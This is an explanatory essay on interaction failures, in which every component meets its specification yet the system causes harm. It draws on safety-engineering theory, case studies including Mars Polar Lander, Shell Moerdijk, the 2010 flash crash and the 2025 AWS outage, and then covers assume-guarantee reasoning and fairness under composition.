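# Why component tests and incident reviews miss failures in which no component malfunctioned

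## What does it mean for a system to fail when no part of it malfunctioned?

In safety engineering, an interaction failure is harm caused by how a system's parts act on one another while each part does what its designers specified. Engineers met the problem in chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft long before anyone connected AI models to tools and to one another. People who test or investigate such systems usually look for the part that broke, but in these cases no part did. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson judges that such losses are growing in number and importance. She also expects AI in industrial process control to add to the difficulties of the operators who supervise it.

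### A heater and a window

A room has a thermostat from one maker and a motorised window from another. The thermostat runs the heater whenever the room is below 21°C. The window opens whenever the room is above 19°C, to keep the air fresh. An engineer tests the thermostat at 18, 20 and 22°C, and it correctly runs the heater at 18 and 20 and stops it at 22. A colleague tests the window at the same temperatures, and it correctly stays shut at 18 and opens at 20 and 22.

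| Room temperature | Heater | Window | Effect on the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 19°C | on | shut | warms up |
| 19°C to 21°C | on | open | the heater runs with the window open |
| Above 21°C | off | open | cools down |

How much energy this wastes depends on the room. Suppose it is 5°C outside, and the room loses 50 watts for each degree of difference between inside and outside when the window is closed, and 60 watts more per degree when it is open. Holding the room at 21°C takes 50 × 16 = 800 watts with the window closed and 110 × 16 = 1,760 watts with it open, which a 2,000-watt heater can supply. So the room warms past 19°C, the window opens, and the thermostat holds the room at 21°C, which keeps the window open. An occupant who checks the display sees the requested 21°C, but heating uses about 42 kilowatt-hours a day instead of 19.

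Neither threshold is wrong. The heater runs below a temperature *H*, and the window opens above a temperature *W*. The heater can run with the window open exactly when *W* < *H*, over a band *H* − *W* wide, which here is two degrees. The two thresholds are in different makers' documents, and nobody wrote down how they should relate.

*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026), a paper on smart homes, describes two cases similar to this one. In the first, the open window cools the room enough to restart the heater, so the two devices keep triggering each other although neither rule is incorrect. In the second, a flat has three sensible rules: a robot vacuum cleans every day, a motion sensor in the entrance hall sets a "someone is home" flag, and the front door unlocks when that flag comes on during the day. When the vacuum passes the sensor while nobody is home, the front door unlocks.

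In *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018) classified the ways smart-home apps can clash and tested one of them. They wrote two apps that sent opposite commands to the same window switch when the television came on. Over repeated runs, the switch sometimes only turned on, sometimes only turned off, and sometimes did both, in either order. Each app sent the command its programmers intended, but nobody could predict how the window would end up.

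### The terms

A *component* is a part of a system with its own specification, such as a program, a model, a sensor, a procedure or a person's role. A *specification* is the written or agreed statement of what the component must do and under what conditions. A *malfunction* is behaviour that departs from the specification under those conditions. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not malfunction, because nobody had designed them to stop a car in that distance.

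A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions in its surroundings. In their handbook for engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, from deaths to a leak of sensitive information. In the flat with the vacuum, the hazard is an unlocked door with nobody at home, which would lead to a loss if a burglar came by. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing a hazard with its causes. The hazard of a vehicle coming too close to an obstacle, for example, can result from brake failure, but it can also arise when the brakes work perfectly.

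An *emergent property* is a property of the whole system that an engineer cannot determine from any component alone. Safety is the standard example. Leveson points out that an engineer can determine a valve's reliability on a bench, but cannot say whether the valve is safe without knowing the plant around it. An emergent property can still be easy to check. Anyone with both makers' documents could tell in a minute whether *W* < *H*, but nobody could tell from the thermostat's document alone.

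An *interaction failure* is harm caused by the way components act on one another while each meets its specification. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident and contrasts it with a component failure accident.

### Reliability is not safety

Leveson argues that safety and reliability are different properties, though engineers often treat safety as a matter of making parts more reliable. *Reliability* is the probability that something meets its specification over time and under given conditions, while *safety* is the absence of losses. A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it turns out its product for years while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. A gun that always fires when someone pulls the trigger is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but it is safe only in the desert.

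A system can also be safe without being reliable. Designers of fail-safe equipment accept that parts will break and design them to break harmlessly. An operator who ignores the prescribed procedure is by definition unreliable, but sometimes this prevents an accident because the procedure is dangerous in the circumstances. Leveson remarks that organisations praise such operators if the outcome is good and punish them if it is bad.

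Improving a component's reliability can even make matters worse. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage. Similarly, in the heated room, a more accurate thermostat would waste just as much energy, but the waste would stop if the window motor jammed with the window shut.

Leveson concedes that her contrast between reliability and safety is slightly simplified, since heat or magnetic interference from the surroundings can affect a part's reliability. Her main point still holds, because engineers can define and measure a component's basic reliability in isolation, but not its safety.

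### Perrow's two conditions

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to the subject through the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, he names two conditions that make some systems prone to accidents that better-trained operators and extra safety devices will not prevent.

*Interactive complexity* means that components can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines *tight coupling* as each part having close links to many others, so that a change in one rapidly affects the rest. According to Perrow, delays are impossible in a tightly coupled system, the steps must come in a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.

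Tight coupling and unexpected interactions can occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled, but people understand how its parts affect one another. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it has plenty of slack; for example, someone can stand in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant has both, and Perrow thought accidents in such systems were inevitable, though rare. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic.

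Perrow's accidents differ from Leveson's in an important way. Perrow's begin with two or more failures, perhaps small, that combine to defeat the safeguards; he counts four at Three Mile Island. Dulac and colleagues observe that accidents can also arise when working components interact in unsafe ways. The difference is somewhat smaller than it looks, because Perrow counts failures of design and procedure as well as equipment. Still, his typical accident requires several failures, whereas the heated room can fail without any of its devices failing.

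The room also lacks both of Perrow's conditions, complexity and tight coupling. It has only two devices, the temperature changes slowly, and the occupant can shut the window at any time. So an interaction failure requires neither condition. Complexity makes people less likely to foresee the interaction, and tight coupling leaves them less time to intervene. That is probably why the cases people remember come from power stations and aircraft, and why an open window only raises the heating bill.

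### Is there not always a defect?

Many engineers will find this too generous to the designers. They will argue that somebody should have thought about the window, so the system did contain a defect in its requirements or design.

The dependability literature, the body of research on when people can justifiably trust a computing system, gives this objection a precise form. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, judge a system by its function, meaning what people intend it to do. A service can therefore fail either by departing from its specification or by following a specification that did not adequately describe the function. A *fault*, in their vocabulary, is whatever one judges to have caused the trouble. Their classification covers faults that developers introduce while building the system, and it includes specification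 faults such as omissions and unwarranted assumptions. By this account, the heated room contains an ordinary fault, because nobody wrote the requirement that *W* must be at least as high as *H*.

RVS, a computer science research group in Bielefeld, suggests in *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part of the system. If so, one could always say that the interface failed.

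The objection is correct about the design, and Leveson herself places the problem in the overall system design. In her 2026 article, she traces most software-related losses to errors in the requirements. Both sides agree that such accidents happen to flawed systems. The objection also means that showing every part worked does not clear the people who put the parts together.

It is much less useful to a tester, who compares what a component does with an expected result taken from the specification. If the thermostat's specification leaves out windows, the expected result at 20°C is "heater on", and the thermostat passes. It will still pass if the tester checks every tenth of a degree and repeats the tests many times. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that where the specification is at fault, people may recognise the event as a failure only afterwards, through its consequences.

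Marghalani and colleagues had a language model look for conflicts among 203 automation rules from 70 apartments, with and without a graph of which devices affect which physical quantities. The graph recorded, for example, that a running vacuum sets off the motion sensor. Having the graph cut classification errors by 36.7% and raised the F1 score from 0.59 to 0.79. F1 combines missed conflicts and false alarms, and is 1 when there are neither. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the score to 0.95 with the graph but barely helped without it. The researchers were testing their own system on their own set of rules, so the exact figures may not carry over to other homes. But the pattern is what one would expect if the decisive facts are about the layout of the hallway and the wiring, which aren't in any of the rules.

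It is also hard to say where the defect is. The owner of the room could raise *W* to 22, lower *H* to 18, or connect the two devices so that the heater stops when the window opens. Each repair treats a different document as the defective one. The heating company tado° chose to change the thermostat, which detects sudden changes in temperature or humidity that suggest an open window, then alerts the occupant or, for customers with an extra service, switches the heating off. The requirement is easy enough to write and test once someone has thought of open windows.

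Under such a requirement, a thermostat that keeps heating a room with an open window is malfunctioning. The same physical event can therefore be an interaction failure in one home and a malfunction in another, depending on the thermostat's specification. Likewise, an interface becomes a component when somebody writes a specification for it. Until then, it can't malfunction because it has no specification to violate.

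"No component malfunctioned" means here that each component met its specification as it stood when the event happened. Requirements added afterwards do not count. The definition also covers people, so an operator who followed a bad procedure did not malfunction. The design may still have been unsound, and the harm may have been foreseeable. An accident falls outside the category if a single broken sensor contributed to the harm, even if most of the damage came from the way the other parts interacted.

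## Which accidents outside AI happened while the parts worked as designed?

Real accidents are less clear-cut than the heated room example. In the four below, parts working as designed caused most or all of the damage, but each case also includes something a strict reader could count as a malfunction, such as a dropped requirement or a neglected procedure.

### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, shortly before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and NASA never heard from it again. Lockheed Martin Astronautics had built the lander for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000) traced the probable cause to how the landing legs, their sensors and the flight software interacted.

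The descent engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust could tip the lander over. Each of the three legs therefore carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground, and the software stopped the engines when the first leg touched down. The legs unfolded much earlier, at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The jolt of unfolding could make a sensor signal touchdown for a moment. The software worked as follows:

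1. From several minutes before entry, it read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. The designers started this early to keep the processor's workload constant, because sudden changes in workload had caused trouble on other missions.
2. If a sensor signalled touchdown on two readings in a row, the software stored "landed" for that leg.
3. When the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, the software checked the sensors. It marked any sensor that was signalling touchdown at that moment as failed, and ignored it from then on.
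4. After this check, it stopped the engines as soon as any leg with a good sensor had "landed" stored.

The program stored a false touchdown reading at 1,500 metres and never cleared it. By 40 metres the false signal had long since ended, so the sensor passed the check. The software then acted on the stored reading and immediately stopped the engines. The lander would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

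Whether this happened depended on how long the false signal lasted. At one reading every 10 milliseconds, a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds cannot cover two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. Between those lengths the chance rises evenly, so a signal of 16 milliseconds has a 60% chance. After the loss, engineers unfolded the legs of a sister lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. JPL reports signals of 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. A false signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines, and each test produced one long enough to do so for certain.

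The program followed its specification, which required it to report a landing after two consecutive touchdown readings from any good sensor, and to test the sensors when the landing logic was switched on. The requirements for the whole lander also prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure later changed to 40. Somebody left this rule out when copying the requirements into the software specification. Even the full requirements did not mention false signals from the legs.

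Engineers had tested all the parts involved. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal, but nobody recognised its importance. Two weeks later, colleagues reviewed the touchdown code line by line without the engineer responsible for the sensors. Testers also simulated a sensor stuck permanently on "touchdown". The software correctly ignored it, which made them more confident in the design.

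They came closest to finding the problem on 4 June 1998, when they unfolded the legs of the assembled spacecraft with the touchdown code running. The sensors were wired wrongly because of an error in a drawing, so no signal reached the software. Technicians noticed this when they pushed up on the footpads and got no response. They corrected the wiring, pushed again and got the right response, but did not unfold the legs a second time. JPL's board thought unfolding them again might have revealed the problem.

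Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal among the things that could go wrong, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its tests reassured them. Engineers found the error during a test of the next lander, when one of them pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised that the engines still shut down. Adding one line of code to reset the stored value fixed the error.

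Nobody has confirmed that this destroyed the lander, because it sent no data during its descent. The board had little doubt about the probable cause but could not rule out others. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) described an early shutdown as almost certain if the lander got as far as firing its descent engines, but there was no way to know whether it did. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the other possibilities the board described to Congress included a landing site too rough to survive and a parachute that came down on the lander.

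If the probable cause is correct, this is a very clear example of an accident in which the parts worked as designed. The legs unfolded, the sensors behaved as they were known to behave, and the software met its specification. The wiring fault was a malfunction, but technicians repaired it before launch, and its only effect was to hide the problem from the testers. The dropped sentence is the strongest reason to doubt that the software worked as designed. NASA's team blamed inadequate software design and systems testing, and someone who judges the software by the lander's requirements rather than by its own specification can reasonably call it defective.

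### Shell Moerdijk, 2014

At about 22:48 on 3 June 2014, two explosions destroyed part of Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, injuring two people and throwing debris up to 800 metres. Shell had just replaced the catalyst pellets in the unit's two reactors, and operators were warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, to prepare them for production.

Before the explosions at Shell Moerdijk, everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst. The belief came from a 1977 laboratory test in which Shell heated the two together to 130°C and saw no reaction. The catalyst later changed, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, 2015). Around 2000 Shell approved a catalyst from another supplier, after trials that did not include ethylbenzene. In 2011 the supplier changed its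 production process, and the share of chromium(VI) compounds rose from 0.1–0.2% to as much as 5%. These compounds can react strongly with fuels.

The new pellets still met the specification that Shell and the supplier had agreed, so the supplier did not announce the change, although the pellets' safety data sheet listed the new composition. When Shell assessed the risks of the new pellets in 2014, its staff assumed that they had the same properties as the old ones and did not test them with ethylbenzene. KIVI's *Boom what happened*, a Dutch engineering society's account of a talk by a Shell safety engineer, explains that Shell's experiments on runaway reactions left out this combination because ethylbenzene was considered inert.

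The reactor's design made matters worse. The 1977 test imitated a reactor in which the pellets lie submerged in liquid. At Moerdijk the liquid trickled over them from above, and a stream of nitrogen helped spread it. The liquid carried heat away from wet pellets, but dry patches could overheat. On the night of the accident about 240 kilograms of nitrogen an hour flowed through the reactors, roughly half of the 475 the designers had calculated. The flow of ethylbenzene to one reactor also fell almost to zero twice in the last hour.

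At about 90°C the ethylbenzene began to react with the catalyst. The dry patches grew hotter, which started a second reaction that released gas. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to show this. Gas normally passed through two separation vessels to a flare, a large burner that disposes of it. Liquid must not reach the flare, so a protection device closed the gas line whenever the liquid in the second vessel rose too high. The device closed the line at about 22:16, and the gas then had no way out. Half an hour later, the pressure rose within two minutes from about 7 bar to the reactor's bursting point.

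Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, concluded that none of the physical safety equipment failed until the reactor and a separation vessel burst. The device on the gas line did what its designers intended. The pressure-relief devices were not built for such a rapid rise in pressure, because the designers assumed that a runaway reaction was impossible. In her 2026 article, Leveson adds that the control system was set up for normal production and gave the operators little help during a restart. It also did not reopen the gas line automatically. Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, notes that the liquid level returned to normal, but the operator did not reset the device.

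The equipment is a good example of an interaction failure, and the catalyst is an even better one because it became dangerous while staying within its specification. The people and procedures are a less clear example. Some of the operators' mistakes did not violate their work instructions, which omitted both the nitrogen flow and the designers' warming limit of 30°C an hour. The operators and a process engineer chose 50°C an hour.

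The Dutch Safety Board did find that Shell had broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment whenever equipment, materials or procedures changed. The Board also judged that the operators should have stabilised or stopped the process when it passed critical limits and alarms went off. The operators took the fluctuations for a normal part of starting up, and neither the operator at the controls nor the team leader had restarted this unit after a catalyst change before. A district court later fined Shell €2.5 million for breaking environmental and workplace safety law in this accident and a separate leak (DutchNews.nl, *Shell fined €2.5m over blast and leak at Moerdijk plant*, 2019).

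Moerdijk does not strictly qualify, because this report counts procedures and people's roles as components. It is still instructive because following the warm-up instructions would not have been enough to keep the operators safe. The Board believed that a basic laboratory test would have revealed the reaction. Repeating the 1977 test with the new pellets would probably have shown it, since that test went up to 130°C and the reaction began at 90°C.

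### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 pm a large investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its other holdings. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The firm used a program set to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Linking sales to volume is a common precaution because a busy market can usually absorb more sales.

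Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions. When their holdings grew too big, their programs sold, often to one another. Each resale added to trading volume, so the original selling program sped up.

Suppose other people trade 30,000 contracts a minute and the program sells 9% of that number, or 2,700. If short-term traders pass each of those contracts on five times, the program's sales and the resales add 16,200 to the recorded volume. In the next minute, the program sells 9% of 46,200, or about 4,200. If this continues, its sales level off at about 5,900 a minute, more than twice the original rate, even though no new buyers have arrived who want to keep the contracts.

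The regulators found that in one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts, and in the last four and a half minutes the price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5%. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to recover.

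By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after an unusually large price move so that staff could investigate. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but when many firms paused together, few serious buyers were left. The remaining offers included "stub quotes", which dealers posted at prices far from the market, such as one cent, to satisfy a duty to always quote a price. Nobody expected these quotes to lead to trades. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their value moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

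The selling program had never really been tried in these conditions. The firm had sold a similar amount within the previous year, but it had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours, while the whole order on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The regulators concluded that automated selling that ignores prices can cause extreme price movements in a stressed market, and that high trading volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb more selling.

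CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed the weight the regulators gave to one order. It replied that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was being carried out. But the regulators' explanation does not depend on the order being large compared with total volume, because much of that volume came from traders passing the same contracts around.

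The parts here met their specifications unusually well. The selling program kept to its 9% rule, the high-frequency traders kept to their limits, and the pauses and stub quotes did what their owners intended. But some price data reached traders late, though the regulators did not think this had caused the crash. A London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, had also been placing large sell orders that afternoon that he meant to cancel, a form of manipulation known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. How much his orders contributed is disputed. They may have weakened the market beforehand, but they do not explain why the selling program sped up as buyers disappeared. Exchanges have since adopted further safeguards, including limits on how far a single share's price can move before trading pauses.

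### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a large group of Amazon's data centres in Virginia lost access to DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services and customers' applications depend on. The database itself was working. Amazon Web Services explained the cause in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025).

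Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that turns names into network addresses. Because Amazon's servers change constantly, it keeps these records up to date automatically. A program called the DNS Planner writes plans that list which addresses each name should lead to. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. They work independently in separate locations, so that the updates continue if one of them breaks down. Two of these copies, here A and B, were involved in the outage:

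1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started to apply it. Unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. Enactor B picked up one of them and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and replaced B's new plan with its own old one. Its check from the start was by now out of date.
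4. Enactor B had finished and ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted A's plan, which was now in use, and the record was left without any addresses.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to restore the record by hand. They did this by 2:25 am, a little over two and a half hours after the trouble began.

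Amazon attributes the outage to a latent defect in its automated DNS management, specifically a race condition, which is an error that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. Whether a component malfunctioned depends on what one counts as a component. The DNS management system as a whole did malfunction, since it was supposed to keep the record correct. But the individual programs seem to have worked as designed. Enactor A made the check that its designers had given it, and B deleted only plans that were long out of date. The designers had overlooked that a plan could become too old between the check and the update.

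This case is borderline because Amazon has not published the Enactor's specification. A complied if the specification only required an Enactor to check its plan before starting, but malfunctioned if it required an Enactor never to replace a newer plan with an older one. Engineers who call this an ordinary software bug have a good argument.

What followed is a better example, although a DNS failure triggered it. Amazon's EC2 service rents out virtual servers, and a management program keeps a "lease" on each physical machine that runs them. The program must renew each lease regularly, which depends on the DynamoDB database. Many leases expired during the outage, and when the database came back, the program tried to renew them all at once. There were too many to finish before the attempts timed out, and the program put them back in the queue, which added to the load. Engineers had no established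 procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines that ran the program, and the program had recovered by 5:28 am.

New virtual servers then started faster than Amazon's network could receive their settings. Health checks on Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, failed for machines that were working but not yet reachable, and an automatic safeguard removed capacity that customers needed. Engineers switched this safeguard off at 9:36 am. Amazon turned off the automated DNS updates for DynamoDB worldwide until it could correct the race condition. It also announced new tests of how EC2's management program recovers, in addition to its existing large-scale tests.

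### The four cases compared

The checks in the last column come partly from the inquiries and partly from the sequence of events. Each check needs at least two of the parts, though a realistic substitute can replace one of them.

| Case | Parts | Unstated assumption | Check that would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | Legs, touchdown sensors, flight software | A stored touchdown signal can only come from the ground | Unfold the legs with correctly wired sensors and the touchdown code running |
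| Shell Moerdijk, 2014 | Catalyst, ethylbenzene, gas-line protection, pressure relief, operators and their instructions | Any catalyst within the agreed specification is inert to ethylbenzene | Heat the new catalyst with ethylbenzene in a laboratory |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Selling program, high-frequency traders, automatic pauses, stub quotes | High trading volume means that there are enough willing buyers | Simulate the selling program among traders who quickly resell what they buy |
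| AWS outage, 2025 | DNS Planner, DNS Enactors, clean-up process | A plan that is new when an Enactor starts is still new when it finishes | Delay one Enactor halfway through while another applies a newer plan and cleans up |

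## Why can every part pass its tests while the whole is unsafe?

All four accidents depended on an assumption that the designers of one part made about another. Component tests rarely check such assumptions. At best, a test of one part shows that if assumption A holds, the part guarantees G. The tester usually arranges for A to hold before starting, often without noticing. For example, an engineer who tests a thermostat on a bench doesn't test how it behaves in a room with an open window.

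*Assume-guarantee reasoning* combines such conditional statements into a conclusion about the whole system. It also lets an engineer identify the exact step that goes wrong.

### The missing step

The method goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who described a program by a condition that holds before it runs and another that holds afterwards. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Misra and Chandy later extended the idea to distributed systems, in which many parts run at once. A component's *contract* now consists of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), the assumption and guarantee both apply at every time step, so it is not enough to check an assumption once at the start, as Amazon's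 DNS Enactor did.

Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for "any system that contains component M and satisfies A also satisfies P". The simplest rule for two components, which *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses, then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: the first component ensures P, provided that A holds.
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: the second component ensures A, whatever happens around it.
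3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together ensure P.

In the heated room, let P be "the heater never runs while the window is open". The contracts look like this:

| | Thermostat | Window |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker documented and tested | The heater runs only below 21°C | The window opens only above 19°C |
| Assumption needed for P | The window is shut whenever the room is below 21°C | The heater is off whenever the room is above 19°C |
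| What the other device really ensures | The window is shut at 19°C and below | The heater is off at 21°C and above |

Here M₁ is the thermostat and M₂ is the window. The first premise is true, because the heater runs only below 21°C and the assumption keeps the window shut at those temperatures. The second premise is false, because the window is open at 20°C. The tests in the first row are all correct, but none of them tests the second premise. If *W* is at least as high as *H*, that premise is true and P follows.

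Mars Polar Lander fits the same pattern. The software would have worked if nothing but the ground could set off a lasting touchdown signal. This assumption was about the legs and sensors, and the 1997 leg test contradicted it, but no one had written it down for engineers to check the result against.

### What carries over from the parts to the whole

Matching every assumption with another part's guarantee doesn't always make the whole safe. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015), which uses a contract-checking tool called AGREE, describes two components that each assume positive inputs and guarantee positive outputs. If each one's output is the other's input, each assumption seems to follow from the other component's guarantee. But if both components simply copy their input, both can output −1 forever. Neither violates its contract, because neither receives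 a positive input.

Adding time can repair the argument. If both outputs start positive and each copy takes one step, both are still positive after one step, then after two, and so on. This works for claims that something bad never happens, which logicians call *safety properties* (a narrower use of "safety" than the absence of losses). It does not work for promises that something will eventually happen. If two people at a door each promise to go through after the other, both can keep their promise without either ever going through. Logicians had to develop separate rules for such promises.

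A property of the whole therefore follows from the contracts of the parts if three conditions hold:

1. Each part keeps its guarantee as long as its assumption holds.
2. The other parts' guarantees, together with known facts about the surroundings, ensure every assumption without circular reasoning.
3. The guarantees taken together imply the property.

If these conditions hold, we can know that the system has the property without assembling it. Component tests check only the first condition, and only for the inputs that testers tried. Even a perfect proof about each part would not establish the other two conditions.

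*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that whenever two communicating programs together satisfy P, a part-by-part argument can establish it, using the rule above with some assumption A. The proof takes A to be a complete description of the second program. The second premise is then trivially true, and the first is just the claim that the two programs together satisfy P.

An engineer who uses this A has still analysed the whole system and saved no work. *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012) therefore describes the main challenge as finding a *small* assumption automatically. "The window is shut whenever the room is below 21°C" is small because it leaves out the motor, the hinges and everything else about the window. Reasoning about parts is strong enough in principle, but someone has to think of P and then find the right assumption.

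The strictness of a contract check also matters. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) defines components as incompatible if every environment violates at least one of their assumptions. The thermostat and the window pass this test because both assumptions hold in a summer when the room never drops below 21°C and the heater stays off, but they still waste energy all winter. A certificate that two parts are compatible may only mean that their assumptions all hold in at least one environment.

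### Two fair filters

In the heated room the second condition fails. The third can fail even when every part's guarantee is true and depends on nothing else.

Suppose an employer screens job applicants with two automatic filters. Each filter accepts 50 of the 100 applicants in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B, so an examiner who checks each filter separately for equal acceptance rates passes both filters. However, the two filters accept the same 50 people in group A, while their choices in group B are independent of each other.

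| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by filter 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Accepted by filter 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Accepted by both | 50 | 25 |
| Accepted by at least one | 50 | 75 |

The same two filters favour opposite groups depending on how the employer combines them. If the employer interviews everyone who passes at least one filter, applicants from group B are one and a half times as likely as those from group A to get an interview. If the employer interviews only those who pass both, applicants from group A are twice as likely as those from group B to get one.

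The share of applicants accepted by at least one filter is *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *q*, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates and *q* is the share that both accept. Testing the filters separately gives *p*₁ and *p*₂ but not *q*. If both acceptance rates are 50%, *q* can be anything from 0 to 50%, so the share accepted by at least one filter can be anything from 50% to 100%. Testing each filter separately on a million more applicants would not narrow this range. The examiner could narrow it without the employer's full system by running both filters on the same few hundred people and keeping the paired results. Tests of the whole system would also show the gap, though they have their own limits.

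*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) works out the general theory. It mainly uses *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand have similar chances of acceptance. More exactly, the difference between two people's chances must not exceed their distance on some agreed scale of relevant differences.

"Fairness Under Composition" proves that colleges can each treat applicants fairly and still produce an unfair result together. The paper uses a scale of how different two students are, and a college is fair if their chances of admission differ by no more than their distance on that scale. For any nontrivial scale, there are colleges that each meet this limit but together exceed it when students need at least one offer, even if every student applies to all of them. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart, so their chances may differ by up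 to 10 percentage points, and each of two colleges accepts the weaker student with a chance of 20% and the stronger one with a chance of 30%. Each college is just within the limit, but if they decide independently, the students' chances of at least one offer are 36% and 51%, a gap of 15 points.

With two identical colleges, the gap between two students' chances of getting at least one offer is the gap at one college multiplied by 2 − *p* − *r*, where *p* and *r* are their chances at one college. The gap therefore grows when *p* and *r* add up to less than 1 and shrinks when they add up to more. Students with chances of 60% and 70% at one college have chances of 84% and 91% with two, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. Dwork and Ilvento prove more generally that fairness survives the addition of another fair college if everyone already has at least an even chance of an offer and the new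 college also gives everyone at least an even chance. Fairness therefore sometimes carries over, but one has to know the acceptance rates to tell whether it does.

They also give an example very close to the two filters. Everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance each time they apply. In the other group, half have a 50% chance and half are certain to get in, so the average is also 75%. After two independent applications, 93.75% of the first group have at least one acceptance, compared with 87.5% of the second. The same calculation applies to the two filters, with more extreme numbers, if everyone in group B has a 50% chance at each filter, while half of group A is certain to pass and the other half is certain to fail.

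Dwork and Ilvento treat their version partly as a technicality of comparing group averages, because the second application brings every individual's chances closer together. The two filters, however, can move individuals' chances further apart. A person in group A with no chance starts 50 points behind someone in group B and ends up 75 points behind.

Their other main theorem is about systems that compete for the same people. Suppose a jobs advertiser and a household-goods advertiser both want the only advertising slot on a web page. Ann and Beth are equally qualified, and the jobs advertiser bids for each of them 80% of the time. The household advertiser bids for Ann 50% of the time and for Beth 10%, which is fair by its own standard because Ann buys more household goods. If the household advertiser wins whenever both bid, Ann sees the job advertisement 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time and Beth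 sees it 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. The theorem shows that no rule for choosing between competing bids can prevent this kind of unequal treatment for every pair of fair advertisers.

The website could treat Ann and Beth equally by combining the advertisers' decisions differently. It could first toss a coin to choose an advertiser, then let that advertiser decide whether to bid. Ann and Beth would each see the job advertisement 40% of the time, and neither advertiser would have to change anything, but the slot would stay empty more often.

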